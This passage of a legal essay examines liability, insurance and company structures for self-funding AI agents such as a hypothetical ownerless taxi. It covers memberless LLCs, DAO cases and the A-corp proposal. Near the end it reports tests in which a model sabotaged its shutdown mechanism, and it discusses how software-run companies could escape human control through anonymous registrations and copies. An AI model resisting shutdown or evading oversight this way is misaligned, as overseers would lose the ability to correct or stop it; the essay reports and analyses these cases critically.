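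Responsibility is harder to assign when the taxi buys its own upgrades. Suppose a freelance programmer's €900 upgrade removes the brake block. The carmaker is responsible only if it authorised or consented to the change, and building a computer that accepts other people's software is not enough. Responsibility passes to whoever makes a "substantial modification" and puts the product back into service. Unless product-safety law sets another test, a modification is substantial only if it changes the car's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger.

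The wallet taxi's company would probably count as the manufacturer of the modified taxi if it ordered the upgrade. The ownerless taxi's software ordered the upgrade itself, but it can't count as the manufacturer because only a natural or legal person can. The pedestrian could still sue the freelancer for supplying defective software, but few freelancers could pay €1 million.

Claims against the maker normally expire ten years after the product first went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period, but minor updates do not. A machine that kept itself running for decades could therefore outlast its maker's liability.

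### Which countries have adopted the rules

EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed that date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so the new rules cover a taxi sold in summer 2026 only if someone substantially modifies it later.

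Many countries were running late in writing the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

The Bundestag scheduled its vote on Germany's new product liability law for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) has since announced that the law passed. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria still had no government bill before parliament five days before the deadline. A pedestrian in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot enforce the directive directly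 against a private company and would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

The new laws will also differ in some respects. The law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) lists Germany and the Netherlands among the countries keeping the development-risk defence, while Finland's draft omits it. If a taxi learned a dangerous behaviour that no test could have revealed, its maker might escape liability in Germany but not in Finland. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the presumption for technically complex cases easier for claimants to use. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

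The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases where nobody can prove a defect. It would have made fault-based claims easier, for example through presumptions, but the European Commission withdrew it after critics said it was complex and would burden developers. Mackey identifies the remaining gap as harm from an agent that acts independently but is not defective. Victims of such harm still depend on each country's ordinary negligence rules and any special regime, such as German keeper liability.

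### The position in the United States

American tort law is mostly state law, and courts apply negligence and product liability to AI case by case. To prove a design defect, many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. For the taxi, the alternative could be software that prevents it from driving once a brake check is overdue.

Courts have not settled whether software by itself counts as a product. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 decision in which a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability claim against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. The decision did not find the developers liable.

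A draft federal law, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The taxi's decision to skip a repair looks like such an action, since the developer never intended it, and the pedestrian is a third party. But the draft targets frontier AI, the most advanced models, so it might not cover a taxi that runs on a small, specialised model. In early December it was only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

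### Finding people behind "ownerless" software

American courts have looked for people behind software that supposedly runs itself. Two federal cases in California involved decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups whose members use digital tokens to vote on how a program operates.

*CFTC v. Ooki DAO* concerned a blockchain program for trading with borrowed money. A company called bZeroX built the program and handed control of it to the defendant, a DAO, in 2021. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, said the founders hoped this would put the program beyond regulators' reach. The CFTC sued the DAO and served the court papers through its website's help chat and a post in its online forum. Judge William Orrick ruled that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a group of people acting together without forming a company.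 The DAO never answered the lawsuit. In June 2023, Orrick ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* went further towards making individual participants pay. Lido pools people's ether and earns rewards for them by helping to run the Ethereum network. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens, lost money and sued under securities law. In November 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria held that Lido could be a general partnership, which people can form by running a business together for profit, even if they never meant to create one. Each partner is personally liable for the partnership's debts. Chhabria let the claims proceed against three investment firms that had allegedly taken part in running Lido, but dismissed those against a fourth because Samuels had alleged too little about its role.

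Neither ruling followed a full trial, since Ooki lost by default and Chhabria had to assume that Samuels's allegations were true. The cases also concerned financial regulation, not injuries. But partners are liable for a partnership's torts too. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), another federal judge in California let a negligence claim proceed on the partnership theory after hackers stole about $55 million from users of the program that later became Ooki.

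Suppose 200 people held tokens that let them vote on the taxi's prices and share its fares. An injured pedestrian could argue that they were partners and sue the richest of them for the whole €1 million. Holders who never voted would have a better defence, judging by Chhabria's dismissal of the firm. These cases apply to software that is called ownerless but has owners in practice. The argument does not work against the ownerless taxi, because nobody votes on its decisions or receives its profits.

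### Why the taxi would rather skip the repair

Liability is also meant to prevent accidents, by making people pay for the harm they cause. This fails when the person or machine making the decision is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages a court might award. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the problem in 1986.

Suppose the taxi has a 1% chance each year of causing €1 million of harm without the brake repair, and a 0.2% chance with it. The repair cuts the expected harm from €10,000 a year to €2,000. It costs €1,000 and saves society €8,000, so it is worthwhile.

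The taxi's own calculation is different, because it can lose only the €5,000 in its wallet:

- Expected payment without the repair: 1% × €5,000 = €50
- Expected payment with the repair: 0.2% × €5,000 = €10

The repair costs the taxi €1,000 and saves it €40. If the taxi's software only compares costs, it will skip the repair every time, even if the courts work perfectly.

In general, the repair pays for the machine only if

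(p₀ − p₁) × A ≥ c

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an accident without and with the repair, A is what the machine stands to lose (up to the full harm), and c is the cost of the repair. Here, A would have to be at least €1,000 / 0.008 = €125,000. Under a negligence rule the figure is €100,000, because a taxi that repaired its brakes would owe nothing even if an accident still happened.

The taxi could lose more than its wallet in a crash, but not enough to justify the repair. If the crash also destroyed the car, worth €40,000, and five years' surplus of about €27,000, the total loss would be €72,000. The repair would then save the taxi €576 on average, which is still less than it costs. A human owner with a house and savings might easily have €125,000 to lose.

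### Compulsory insurance

EU law already requires cars to carry insurance, with minimum cover for injuries of about €1.3 million per victim or €6.45 million per accident. The insurer cannot refuse to pay an injured pedestrian on the grounds that the car broke technical safety rules, for example by having worn brakes.

Whether insurance also prevents the accident depends on whether the insurer knows the condition of the brakes. An insurer that checks them could charge €2,000 a year for this risk if they are sound and €10,000 if they are not, leaving aside its own costs. Skipping the repair would then save €1,000 but add €8,000 to the premium, turning the taxi's yearly surplus of about €5,500 into a loss. If the insurer cannot tell the difference and charges everyone the same, the taxi has even less reason to repair than before, because the insurer now pays the damages and the repair no longer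 saves the taxi even €40. The insurer therefore needs brake data or inspections that the taxi cannot fake with photographs of another car.

Mackey proposes extending compulsory insurance to everyone who deploys high-risk AI, with a pooled fund as the alternative. Payment would not require proof of fault if the deployer had followed approved procedures. Mackey does not explain how victims would fare if the deployer had ignored those procedures, as happened in the pedestrian's case. Insurers may also struggle to set premiums for machines with no accident history. Mackey's example is cyberattacks, some of which have become uninsurable because insurers had too little information about them.

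The ownerless taxi probably cannot even make an insurance contract. Its old company's policy might run for a few more months, but nobody could legally renew it.

### Bonds and staked collateral

A bond is money that somebody sets aside to pay possible victims. The taxi has €5,000 in its wallet, so it would need a bond of €120,000 to make the repair worth its cost. Saving that much at €15 a day would take almost 22 years, and if the taxi borrowed the money at 5%, the interest of €6,000 a year would exceed its surplus. The pedestrian would still receive only an eighth of the damages. Insurance is much cheaper because thousands of cars share the cost of the few that crash.

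Staked collateral is a digital bond. The machine locks tokens in a smart contract and loses them if it causes harm. *The Agent Economy* proposes that agents with worse reputations should have to stake more. It would start with full liability for an agent's creator or operator and gradually shift to insurance and stakes. Its reason for the shift is that sponsors who bear all the risk will keep their agents under tight control, but that control is an advantage for people the agents might harm.

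As with payments for repairs, the smart contract would depend on someone's report, and an agent that did nothing wrong could lose its stake if the report was mistaken. Reputation is a poor basis for setting the size of the stake, since the ratings in current agent registers are easy to fake. Stakes make more sense where the possible harm is small and easy to verify. A €500 stake could cover refunds for an agent that sells €20 data reports, but it would cover very little of the losses of someone hit by a car.

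### Strict liability for whoever releases the machine

Under strict liability, a company with €2 million in assets would have to pay for every accident its taxi causes, so it would bear the full €10,000 of expected harm. It would therefore gain by making brake repairs compulsory in the software before releasing the taxi. The pedestrian would also not have to prove which decision was careless.

Qu and colleagues favour a version of this for self-sovereign agents. Courts could seize the agent's funds, but people who materially enabled its deployment or benefited from it would remain liable for any damages those funds didn't cover, especially if they had left out required safeguards. This would stop an owner from escaping responsibility by moving the profits elsewhere and leaving the agent's wallet almost empty.

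This approach is weak when the harm comes long after the release. A company might release the taxi in 2027 and dissolve in 2029, and the taxi might hit someone in 2034. Lawmakers could require the company to buy long-term insurance before release, but insurers would find it hard to price cover for a machine that may buy new code every year. Qu and colleagues also acknowledge that legal risk may not deter people who release agents anonymously, out of ideology or malice. And if strict liability extended to everyone who published code, it would discourage the volunteer work that the EU's open-source exemption is meant to protect.

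### Compensation funds

A fund can compensate an injured pedestrian when every possible defendant cannot be found or cannot pay. The European Parliament and Council allow, but do not require, EU countries to use or create such funds, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products when the liable firms are insolvent or no longer exist.

EU countries already have bodies that compensate victims of accidents involving uninsured or unidentified vehicles. A pedestrian hit by an ownerless taxi would therefore probably be paid even if the taxi's insurance had lapsed. Insurers usually finance these bodies, so other motorists would bear the cost through their premiums.

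A fund does little to get the brakes repaired. Suppose 10,000 taxis pay equal shares into one. If they all repair their brakes, there are an expected 20 accidents a year and each taxi owes €2,000. A taxi that skips the repair saves €1,000 and adds €8,000 of expected harm, but its share of that harm is only 80 cents. If every taxi skipped the repair, the expected number of accidents would rise to 100 and each taxi would owe €10,000. To encourage repairs, the fund would have to charge badly maintained taxis more, which requires the same inspections as insurance.

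People who lose money to a purely digital agent have much less protection than the pedestrian. EU law has no general insurance requirement for software that trades or does freelance work, and the product liability directive does not cover purely financial loss. If nobody can find the agent's operator, victims may have only the contents of the agent's wallet to share, and only if a court can reach them.

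## Companies and trusts run by software

Lawyers could put the taxi into a holding entity, which is a company, trust, foundation or association that legally owns the assets an agent uses. A company would give such victims someone to sue and the charging station a party to contract with, because it remains a legal person even if nobody is paying attention to it. People normally run these entities, but anyone who wants a machine to act as an owner will be tempted to let the software do it instead. The taxi's software would then make decisions for the company that owns the taxi.

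This would not make the injured pedestrian any richer, because the company would be as judgment-proof as the taxi was without it.

### A company without members

The best-known design uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form whose owners are called members. A private contract, the operating agreement, sets out how the company works. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) argued that an LLC could have no members and follow a program's decisions. Bayern's example was a network of vending machines whose software pays people to install and restock them. The network might charge less than its competitors because it would not need to make a profit.

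Unlike the A-corp, a proposed new kind of company for AI agents, Bayern's design relies on existing law. The main text is the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that states can adopt. Applied to the taxi, the design has four steps:

| What the founder does | Clause of the uniform act (2006 numbering) |
|---|---|
| Files a certificate with the state and becomes the only member | § 201 asks for little more than the company's name, address and registered agent |
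| Has the company adopt an operating agreement that binds it to act as the software decides | § 110(a)(3) lets the agreement govern the company's activities and how it conducts them |
| Transfers the taxi and the rights to its software to the company | § 402 recognises transfers of property to an LLC |
| Resigns, leaving no members | § 701(a)(3) dissolves a company after 90 days in a row without members, but § 110(c) does not list this among the rules that an agreement cannot change |

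The fourth step depends on the difference between mandatory rules and default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. Bayern reads the 90-day limit as a default rule, so the operating agreement could remove it and the company could continue indefinitely. But Bayern concedes that leaving the limit off the list of mandatory rules may have been an oversight.

The second step can fail in some states. *Is a limited liability company a party to and bound by its own operating agreement?*, a post on the blog New York Business Divorce, describes a New York appeal in which the court held that an arbitration clause did not bind Wythe Berry LLC, since nobody had signed the amendment containing it for the company. According to the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell (2025), 20 states have adopted the uniform act, which binds a company to its operating agreement even if the company never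 assented to it, and Delaware has a similar rule. A New York founder could probably avoid the problem by signing twice, once as the member and once for the company.

The founder also has to resign, because the founder's death may not leave the company without members. Under Nevada law (*NRS 86.491*), a dead sole member's status may pass to the heirs unless the company's documents say otherwise. As members, the heirs could then rewrite the taxi company's agreement.

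### Can a company lose its last member and survive?

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, Scherer (2018) rejected Bayern's reading of the statutes. Scherer argued that a New York company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves, because state law defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Scherer also read the uniform act as requiring members or managers to run the company, and thought that courts would refuse to enforce a result so far from what the legislatures intended.

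Bayern (2019) answered these points in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute describes cases in which a company without members does not dissolve. The uniform act defines a member-managed company only as one that is not manager-managed, which does not establish that it must have members. Virginia allows people to form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default time limit for finding a member. These provisions allow for "shelf" companies, which lawyers form in advance for future clients.

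Bayern's argument about definitions is the stronger one, but the example of shelf companies is not enough to support the design. A shelf company does not have members yet, whereas the taxi's company would never have any again. A judge could accept that an agreement may extend the 90-day limit and still refuse to let it remove the limit altogether.

Dissolution would not end the company at once. It starts a period of winding up, in which the company pays its debts, sells its assets and can still sue. Bayern notes that this can take years and that people who are not members may carry it out. A dissolved company could therefore still follow a program's instructions for a time, but only to close the business.

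Bayern also doubts that a court would get an early chance to intervene. Suppose a robot's company buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that no human runs the company. It is unclear what legal wrong they could allege, or who should get the house if the company dissolved. The taxi's company is more likely to end up in court, because an injured pedestrian would have an obvious claim, but the pedestrian would want the company to exist at least until it paid compensation.

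### Owners that own each other, and owners who cannot act

Bayern has two alternatives for states that require companies to have members. In the first, the founder sets up companies A and B, makes each the only member of the other and then leaves both. Each company always has a member, and both follow the software. American corporations generally cannot vote shares held in such a circle, but most LLC statutes have no equivalent rule. Even if they did, neither company would need to vote, because the operating agreements already set out what each must do.

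In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) called Bayern's memberless version questionable under both the New York statute and the uniform act, but accepted that the circular version could work. This concession is more persuasive because LoPucki is the design's fiercest opponent.

The second alternative keeps human members but leaves them powerless. The founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to join. Any change needs the consent of 990 members, and the founder pays 20 of them to vote against everything, so no change can pass. A simpler version needs only four friends who support the project and an agreement that they can interfere with the software only if all four consent.

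Making 1,000 strangers members puts the design at some risk, because each of them could ask a court to dissolve the company. Under the uniform act, a court can do so if the company cannot reasonably carry on under its own agreement, and the agreement cannot remove that power. Such requests would probably fail while the taxi was running well, since courts rarely grant them and a company that follows its software is doing what its agreement requires. If the taxi broke down for good, a request could succeed.

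If one state accepts one of these designs, a company that uses it could operate in other states too, because American courts normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs. A company run by software and formed in Virginia could therefore own a taxi in Ohio, though Ohio's rules on brakes and insurance would still apply to the taxi.

### Who signs for an AI-run company

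Software is not a legal person, so it cannot sign the company's first filing. Someone also has to receive court papers afterwards, because a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default. Bayern suggests that the founder hire a lawyer from the start whose only power is to defend the company. States could also let courts serve papers electronically, using digital signatures that software can check. In return, they could require the company to pay a yearly fee and satisfy any judgment against it.

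LoPucki formed a Delaware company, BA 230 Corporation, to test how little human involvement a registry requires. Its certificate provided that it would have no board of directors and that another company, BA 230 LLC, would manage it. Delaware accepted the filing. It also accepted a 2016 annual report that named no director, and in August 2017 it still listed the company as in good standing. But a person had formed the company and completed the report, and no software ran the company. A registry's acceptance also doesn't show that a court would uphold the arrangement.

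The same check applies to any company registered in 2025 or 2026 that advertises itself as run by AI. LoPucki's account of Delaware's rules shows which names to look for and how little each one proves:

| Role | Who can fill it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporator, who makes the first filing | Any person or company | Who filed, possibly on behalf of an unnamed client |
| Registered agent, who receives court papers | A service firm, or the company itself at a staffed Delaware office | An address |
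| Communications contact, to whom the agent forwards papers | A human, who may be a hired stand-in | A name that only the agent needs to have |

The federal tax authority also requires a company applying for a tax number to name an individual human as the "responsible party", and an American company will find it hard to open a bank account without that number. A company whose website says "Run by AI" may therefore still have a person who signed all the important documents. Luna's shop in San Francisco also had people behind it.

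However, the person who signs for a company may not be the one who controls it. Some firms supply nominee directors, who are formally named as a company's directors but follow a client's instructions. LoPucki cites press reports of two people who were each listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies. Nominees' contracts typically let the client replace them at any time without giving a reason. Directors must by law act in the company's interest, but LoPucki argues that many do as they are told and would also follow instructions from software.

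An article on the news site Technical.ly says AI could also manage companies whose members have all died. It favours teaching AI systems to obey the law. A nominee who refused to sign an unlawful document would also offer some protection, until the software found a replacement.

### Crime, and the market for registrations

LoPucki thinks companies controlled only by software would be most successful at crime. A program can already encrypt people's files and collect a ransom in bitcoin. It cannot easily use the money to rent an office, open a bank account or enforce a contract, because each of these requires a legal identity. Using a false human identity is a crime in itself and may be discovered. A company gives the program a lawful identity and can send a different person to every meeting.

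Bayern answers that software can already do all this if one willing human lends it a company. LoPucki replies that a human accomplice makes a difference, because almost any person would stop at some point, the police can threaten a person with prison, and a person cannot be copied. A program can form another company, in some places within an hour, and install a copy of itself there.

LoPucki illustrates the value of copies with ten jurisdictions, each 90% likely to ban software-run companies. A program with a company in each would expect one to survive. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one survives is

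1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

This argument is strongest for software that sells digital services. The police could still tow the taxi, wherever its company was registered.

Bayern thought that legislatures could amend their LLC statutes if they disliked the results. LoPucki doubts it, because governments earn money from registrations and compete for them. Filing fees and franchise taxes made up 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004. A company can register almost anywhere, do business almost anywhere else and remain under the company law of the place where it registered. A state that required human control would therefore lose registrations to states that did not, and the companies could still do business in the stricter state.

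The evidence that founders can stay anonymous is stronger than the evidence that software would exploit this. LoPucki reports an experiment in which J.C. Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 service firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity document. The study is old and the people making the requests were human, but it shows that a dishonest founder could hide their identity, which LoPucki's scenario requires.

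LoPucki proposed requiring every company to name its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. A company run by software would then have to report that it had none or name a false one, whom investigators could question. LoPucki thought the American bill to create such a register was unlikely to pass, but Congress did pass one, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* says the Act initially covered a large share of businesses.

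The register did not last. On 11 August, the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced that American companies would no longer have to report their owners, and that the department would delete what American owners had already reported. The rule took effect three days later, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues. On ownership reporting, the United States is now close to where it was when LoPucki wrote.

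### Other legal forms

Most alternatives to Bayern's company keep a human in charge:

| Form | Who holds title | Who can overrule the software |
|---|---|---|
| Bayern's memberless LLC | The company | No member, only a court or the state |
| Wyoming DAO LLC | The company | Its members |
| Foundation | The foundation | Its board, often under a public supervisor |
| Purpose trust | The trustee | The trustee, an appointed enforcer and the courts |
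| German registered association | The association | Its members and board |

In 2021 Wyoming created a type of LLC for DAOs, the kind of group at issue in the Ooki and Lido cases. Registering protects the members from the personal liability that the Lido investors face as alleged partners. The original statute let a DAO choose to be "algorithmically managed", which sounds like what Bayern wanted. A 2022 amendment instead gave management to the members, alone or together with smart contracts, and required that all the contracts be changeable. A DAO that approves no proposal and takes no action for a year dissolves.

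*DAO Lawyers*, a guide from the law firm Dilendorf, says that a DAO needs no trust because its code is "transparent, immutable, and verifiable". But Wyoming requires that somebody be able to change a DAO company's code. The taxi could use such a company, and the company's software could choose the charging stations, but the members could replace that software.

Software might still gain influence within a company. *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*, a forum post, raises the possibility that AI systems could hold most of a DAO's voting tokens and elect another AI system as its administrator. The tokens would let them direct the company without being legal persons. But a court could ask which human or company owned the tokens, as it could with the money in the taxi's wallet.

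A foundation may suit the ownerless taxi because it has no owners itself, though it has a board, and in Switzerland a public authority supervises it. The Cayman Islands have a hybrid called the foundation company, which can continue without members as long as it has a supervisor. It also needs directors and a locally licensed secretary. The founder could write the software into the foundation's rules, which would oblige the board to follow it within the law. The software still wouldn't control the foundation, because the board decides what the rules mean and signs the payments.

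In a trust, a trustee legally owns property and must use it for someone else's benefit. The software could not be the beneficiary, because it is not a legal person. A purpose trust avoids this problem because it serves an aim rather than a person, such as running a cheap taxi service. English law generally refuses to enforce such trusts unless they are charitable. Many American states allow them, often for only 21 years, and the Cayman Islands let them last indefinitely if they have an appointed enforcer. Fagan expects that as software takes over business decisions, the managers of automated companies will come to resemble trustees, whose main job is to protect property. On that view, the taxi's trustee would let the software handle the fares and intervene if it stopped paying for brake repairs.

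European company law is generally stricter about who may manage. Bayern, Burri and colleagues examined whether German, Swiss and British company forms could house autonomous systems. In Germany, the managing director of an ordinary limited company (GmbH) must be human. LoPucki quotes a clause that makes shareholders liable for the damage if they deliberately or with gross negligence let someone who is ineligible to be a director manage the company. Rules elsewhere vary widely. In a 2006 survey that LoPucki cites, 19 of 32 jurisdictions let companies serve as directors, eight did not and five gave no answer.

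### Truth Terminal's fortune

People built a legal structure around Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became rich in 2024. Andy Ayrey, a researcher and artist from New Zealand, made it by further training an existing language model, partly on long conversations between AI systems. It posts jokes, obscenities and philosophy on the social network X. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin after an exchange there.

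Truth Terminal's larger fortune came from Goatseus Maximus, a joke cryptocurrency that an anonymous person launched in October 2024. The token was based on a mock religion that the chatbot had been promoting. Truth Terminal endorsed the token, and people sent large amounts of it to a wallet associated with the chatbot. The token's total market value passed $1 billion in November, which made the chatbot's share worth millions of dollars on paper. Journalists called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire.

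Truth Terminal has never legally owned anything. Ayrey controlled the chatbot's wallet at first, then set up the Truth Collective, an entity run by people, to hold its digital assets, with the stated hope that an AI may one day be able to own itself. People can also overrule the software at every important point. Ayrey screened its posts before publication, and people manage the wallets and computers. Truth Terminal could not give its money away unless a person agreed and signed.

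The promise to the chatbot is hard to enforce because Truth Terminal could not sue the structure's managers if they spent the money on themselves. A donor, a public authority or another manager might be able to, depending on the structure's terms. Truth Terminal's fortune, like the token sales on Spore.fun, is poor evidence that a machine can support itself.

### terra0's forest

terra0, a group of artists based in Berlin, started from a more ambitious plan. In their 2016 white paper, *Can an augmented forest own and utilise itself?*, Paul Seidler, Paul Kolling and Max Hampshire proposed a forest that would earn its own purchase price:

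1. The founders buy a piece of forest and hand it over to a smart contract, which then owes them the price.
2. Aerial or satellite images show how much wood has grown.
3. The contract sells licences to fell a limited number of trees.
4. The income repays the founders, and the forest then owns itself.
5. Later income can buy more land.

The debt works like the loan Hearn's car receives when it is created. A forest has some advantages over a taxi, since trees don't need charging and can be left standing for years until the price improves. The forest still needs people to fell the trees and to check that buyers take no more than they paid for.

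The first step fails under German law. A sale of land needs a notarised contract, and the buyer becomes the owner only once entered in the land register. The register can list a person or a company but not a smart contract. The smart contract could collect the licence fees, but the founders would still own the forest and could sell it or fell every tree.

The group's later version, *Autonomous Forest*, replaces the self-owning contract with an association of people. A German registered association is a legal person, so it can own land. It needs at least seven members to register, and a court withdraws its legal status if membership falls below three. An association therefore cannot outlast its last member, whereas Bayern's company is meant to.

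The members can also overrule any software they use. Unless the association's articles provide otherwise, members can amend them with three-quarters of the votes cast, but changing the association's purpose requires every member's consent. If the founders made protecting the forest the association's purpose, that purpose would therefore be hard to change later. A program could recommend which trees to fell, but the board would sign the contract with the logger.

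The same form would suit the taxi badly because a registered association cannot exist mainly to run a business, and carrying paying passengers is a business. A group of neighbours might use an association to share a car, but in practice they would be the car's owners, jointly deciding matters such as when to replace its brakes.

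## Proposals to make machines legal persons, and laws against it

A legislature could avoid these workarounds by making the machine a legal person. The ownerless taxi could then own its fares, renew its insurance, owe tax and be sued.

The moral argument for making machines legal persons is that an AI system might deserve rights if it could suffer or had interests of its own. The practical argument is that courts need a defendant that holds assets. Writers on self-funding agents rely on the practical argument, which does not depend on the software having feelings, just as company law does not depend on companies having them.

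### From artificial trustees to "electronic persons"

The American legal scholar Lawrence Solum examined both arguments in 1992, in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*. His practical test case was whether a program could serve as a trustee. One objection was that a program could not pay for its mistakes, and Solum answered that it could carry insurance. A harder objection was that trustees sometimes must use judgment in situations nobody foresaw when writing their instructions.

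In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The Parliament listed this as a long-term option, alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter in 2018. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. Treating a robot like a human would give it human rights, while companies and trusts depend on humans to direct them. Some signatories also feared that manufacturers would use the new status to escape responsibility. The Parliament abandoned the idea in 2020, when it declared that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU's 2024 product liability directive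 instead makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective software.

### The Roman peculium

In Roman law, a *peculium* was a fund that a dependant could trade with, and it could cap what creditors recovered. The dependant was often an enslaved person, who could not own anything, so the fund legally belonged to the master. Before paying creditors, the master could deduct whatever the enslaved person owed him.

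Some legal scholars have proposed a digital version for robots. Suppose the wallet taxi's company registers the €5,000 in the wallet as the taxi's fund. A garage owed €8,000 could then recover at most €5,000, and less if the company had lent the taxi money. The garage could protect itself by checking the fund before starting work.

A pedestrian has no such chance. Roman law had a separate rule for injuries caused by a slave, which generally let the master either pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim. Under that rule, the taxi's company could give the pedestrian a car worth €40,000 instead of paying €1 million. The *peculium* is therefore a better model for contracts than for accidents. It also shows that lawmakers can cap an owner's liability without making the machine a person.

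### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), by two law professors and a philosopher, is the most detailed recent proposal. It begins with the difficulty of finding out which AI system did something. In its example, a user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's models and brings in cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the group has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say where the one that approved the connection came from.

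Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that a court might need to know. "Thin identity" connects an AI system's action to a responsible human. "Thick identity" divides AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty affects the unit that made the decision. They use "goal" to mean only what a system's behaviour tends to bring about.

They consider thin identity insufficient because the responsible human may be dead, abroad or without assets a court could seize, and even a careful owner cannot check every decision. To explain thick identity, they imagine indistinguishable twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. Punishing Anna will not deter Betty if Betty doesn't care about her sister. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, the law has to punish both. Similarly, if 100 taxis run the same software, fining one will influence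 the other 99 only if the software treats the fleet's money as shared.

An A-corp, short for "algorithmic corporation", would be a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would work as follows:

1. The human owners enter the A-corp in a public registry. A later change of owner takes effect only when the registry records it.
2. The owners give a private key to an AI manager. The registry publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the manager's signature. Together these act as the A-corp's digital certificate.
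3. The manager gives other AI systems limited permissions. One might be able to read network settings, and another to spend up to $100.
4. A seller checks the signature and the permission before accepting an order. An order that exceeds the permission fails the check.
5. The law treats every action taken with a valid certificate as the A-corp's own. The A-corp cannot argue that one of its AI systems exceeded its authority.

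The fourth step would prevent the dispute over the €60 charge. The registry would show that the taxi's charging software could spend only €30 at a time, so the station would refuse the order before supplying any electricity.

Arbel and colleagues would base the registry on the kind of certificate that web browsers already use to check websites, rather than on a blockchain, because they want the state to be able to identify the owners. They would eventually make registration compulsory for AI systems that take significant actions in public, and would require businesses to check certificates. Voluntary registration would not protect a pedestrian, who never chose to deal with the taxi.

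The ownerless taxi could not be an A-corp unless a human agreed to own it. The proposal also depends on reliable ownership records, but the American reporting law that Arbel and colleagues cite as a precedent no longer applies to American companies.

### Why property should create stable units

Arbel and colleagues expect AI systems to group themselves by shared goals, because they all need money and computing power to achieve anything and could legally hold these only through an A-corp. Courts would then not have to work out which systems share a goal.

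The first mechanism is incentives. If an A-corp injures someone or breaks a contract, a court can take its assets, leaving its AI manager with less to work with. The manager therefore has a reason to give broad permissions only to systems that would use the money as it would. Suppose the manager has to book a flight to Istanbul and another copy of the same model has to book one to Copenhagen. The manager might let the other copy compare fares for the ride to the airport but not buy plane tickets, and give it broader permissions later if it proved reliable.

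The second mechanism is selection. If a manager gives full control to a system whose goals conflict with its own, both will soon be spending the same money, and the A-corp will go bankrupt. The A-corps that survive will be those that act as a unit. Arbel and colleagues call these mechanisms "markets for personal identity".

The A-corp proposal is more convincing as a way to find a defendant than as a way to prevent accidents. An entity with one registration and one set of assets is a practical target for a lawsuit, even if the software inside it has no consistent goal. But its incentive to take care depends on how much it can lose. Even if a court could identify the taxi as an A-corp, the taxi would still have too little to lose for the brake repair to be worth its cost.

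Selection removes A-corps that run out of money but not those that cause harm without being caught, so it does not solve this problem. An A-corp close to bankruptcy could also injure someone before it disappeared.

The human owners weaken the incentives further. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that owners might withdraw all the money as dividends if the software's goals differed from their own. The AI manager would then have little to protect. They suggest that owners of a successful A-corp might let its AI systems spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. That might suit a research program, but it is unclear what goals a taxi's software would have to spend money on.

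Little direct evidence shows that AI systems would respond to lawsuits in this way. Arbel and colleagues have published an online simulation that lets readers change the legal penalties and watch how language models react, but their article gives no results from it. They also cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the instructions described the running program as the only copy. Arbel and colleagues conclude that some models may treat their copies as part of the same unit. But the change in wording could have influenced the models in other ways, and none of them had money to lose.

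### Treacherous turns and AI oligarchy

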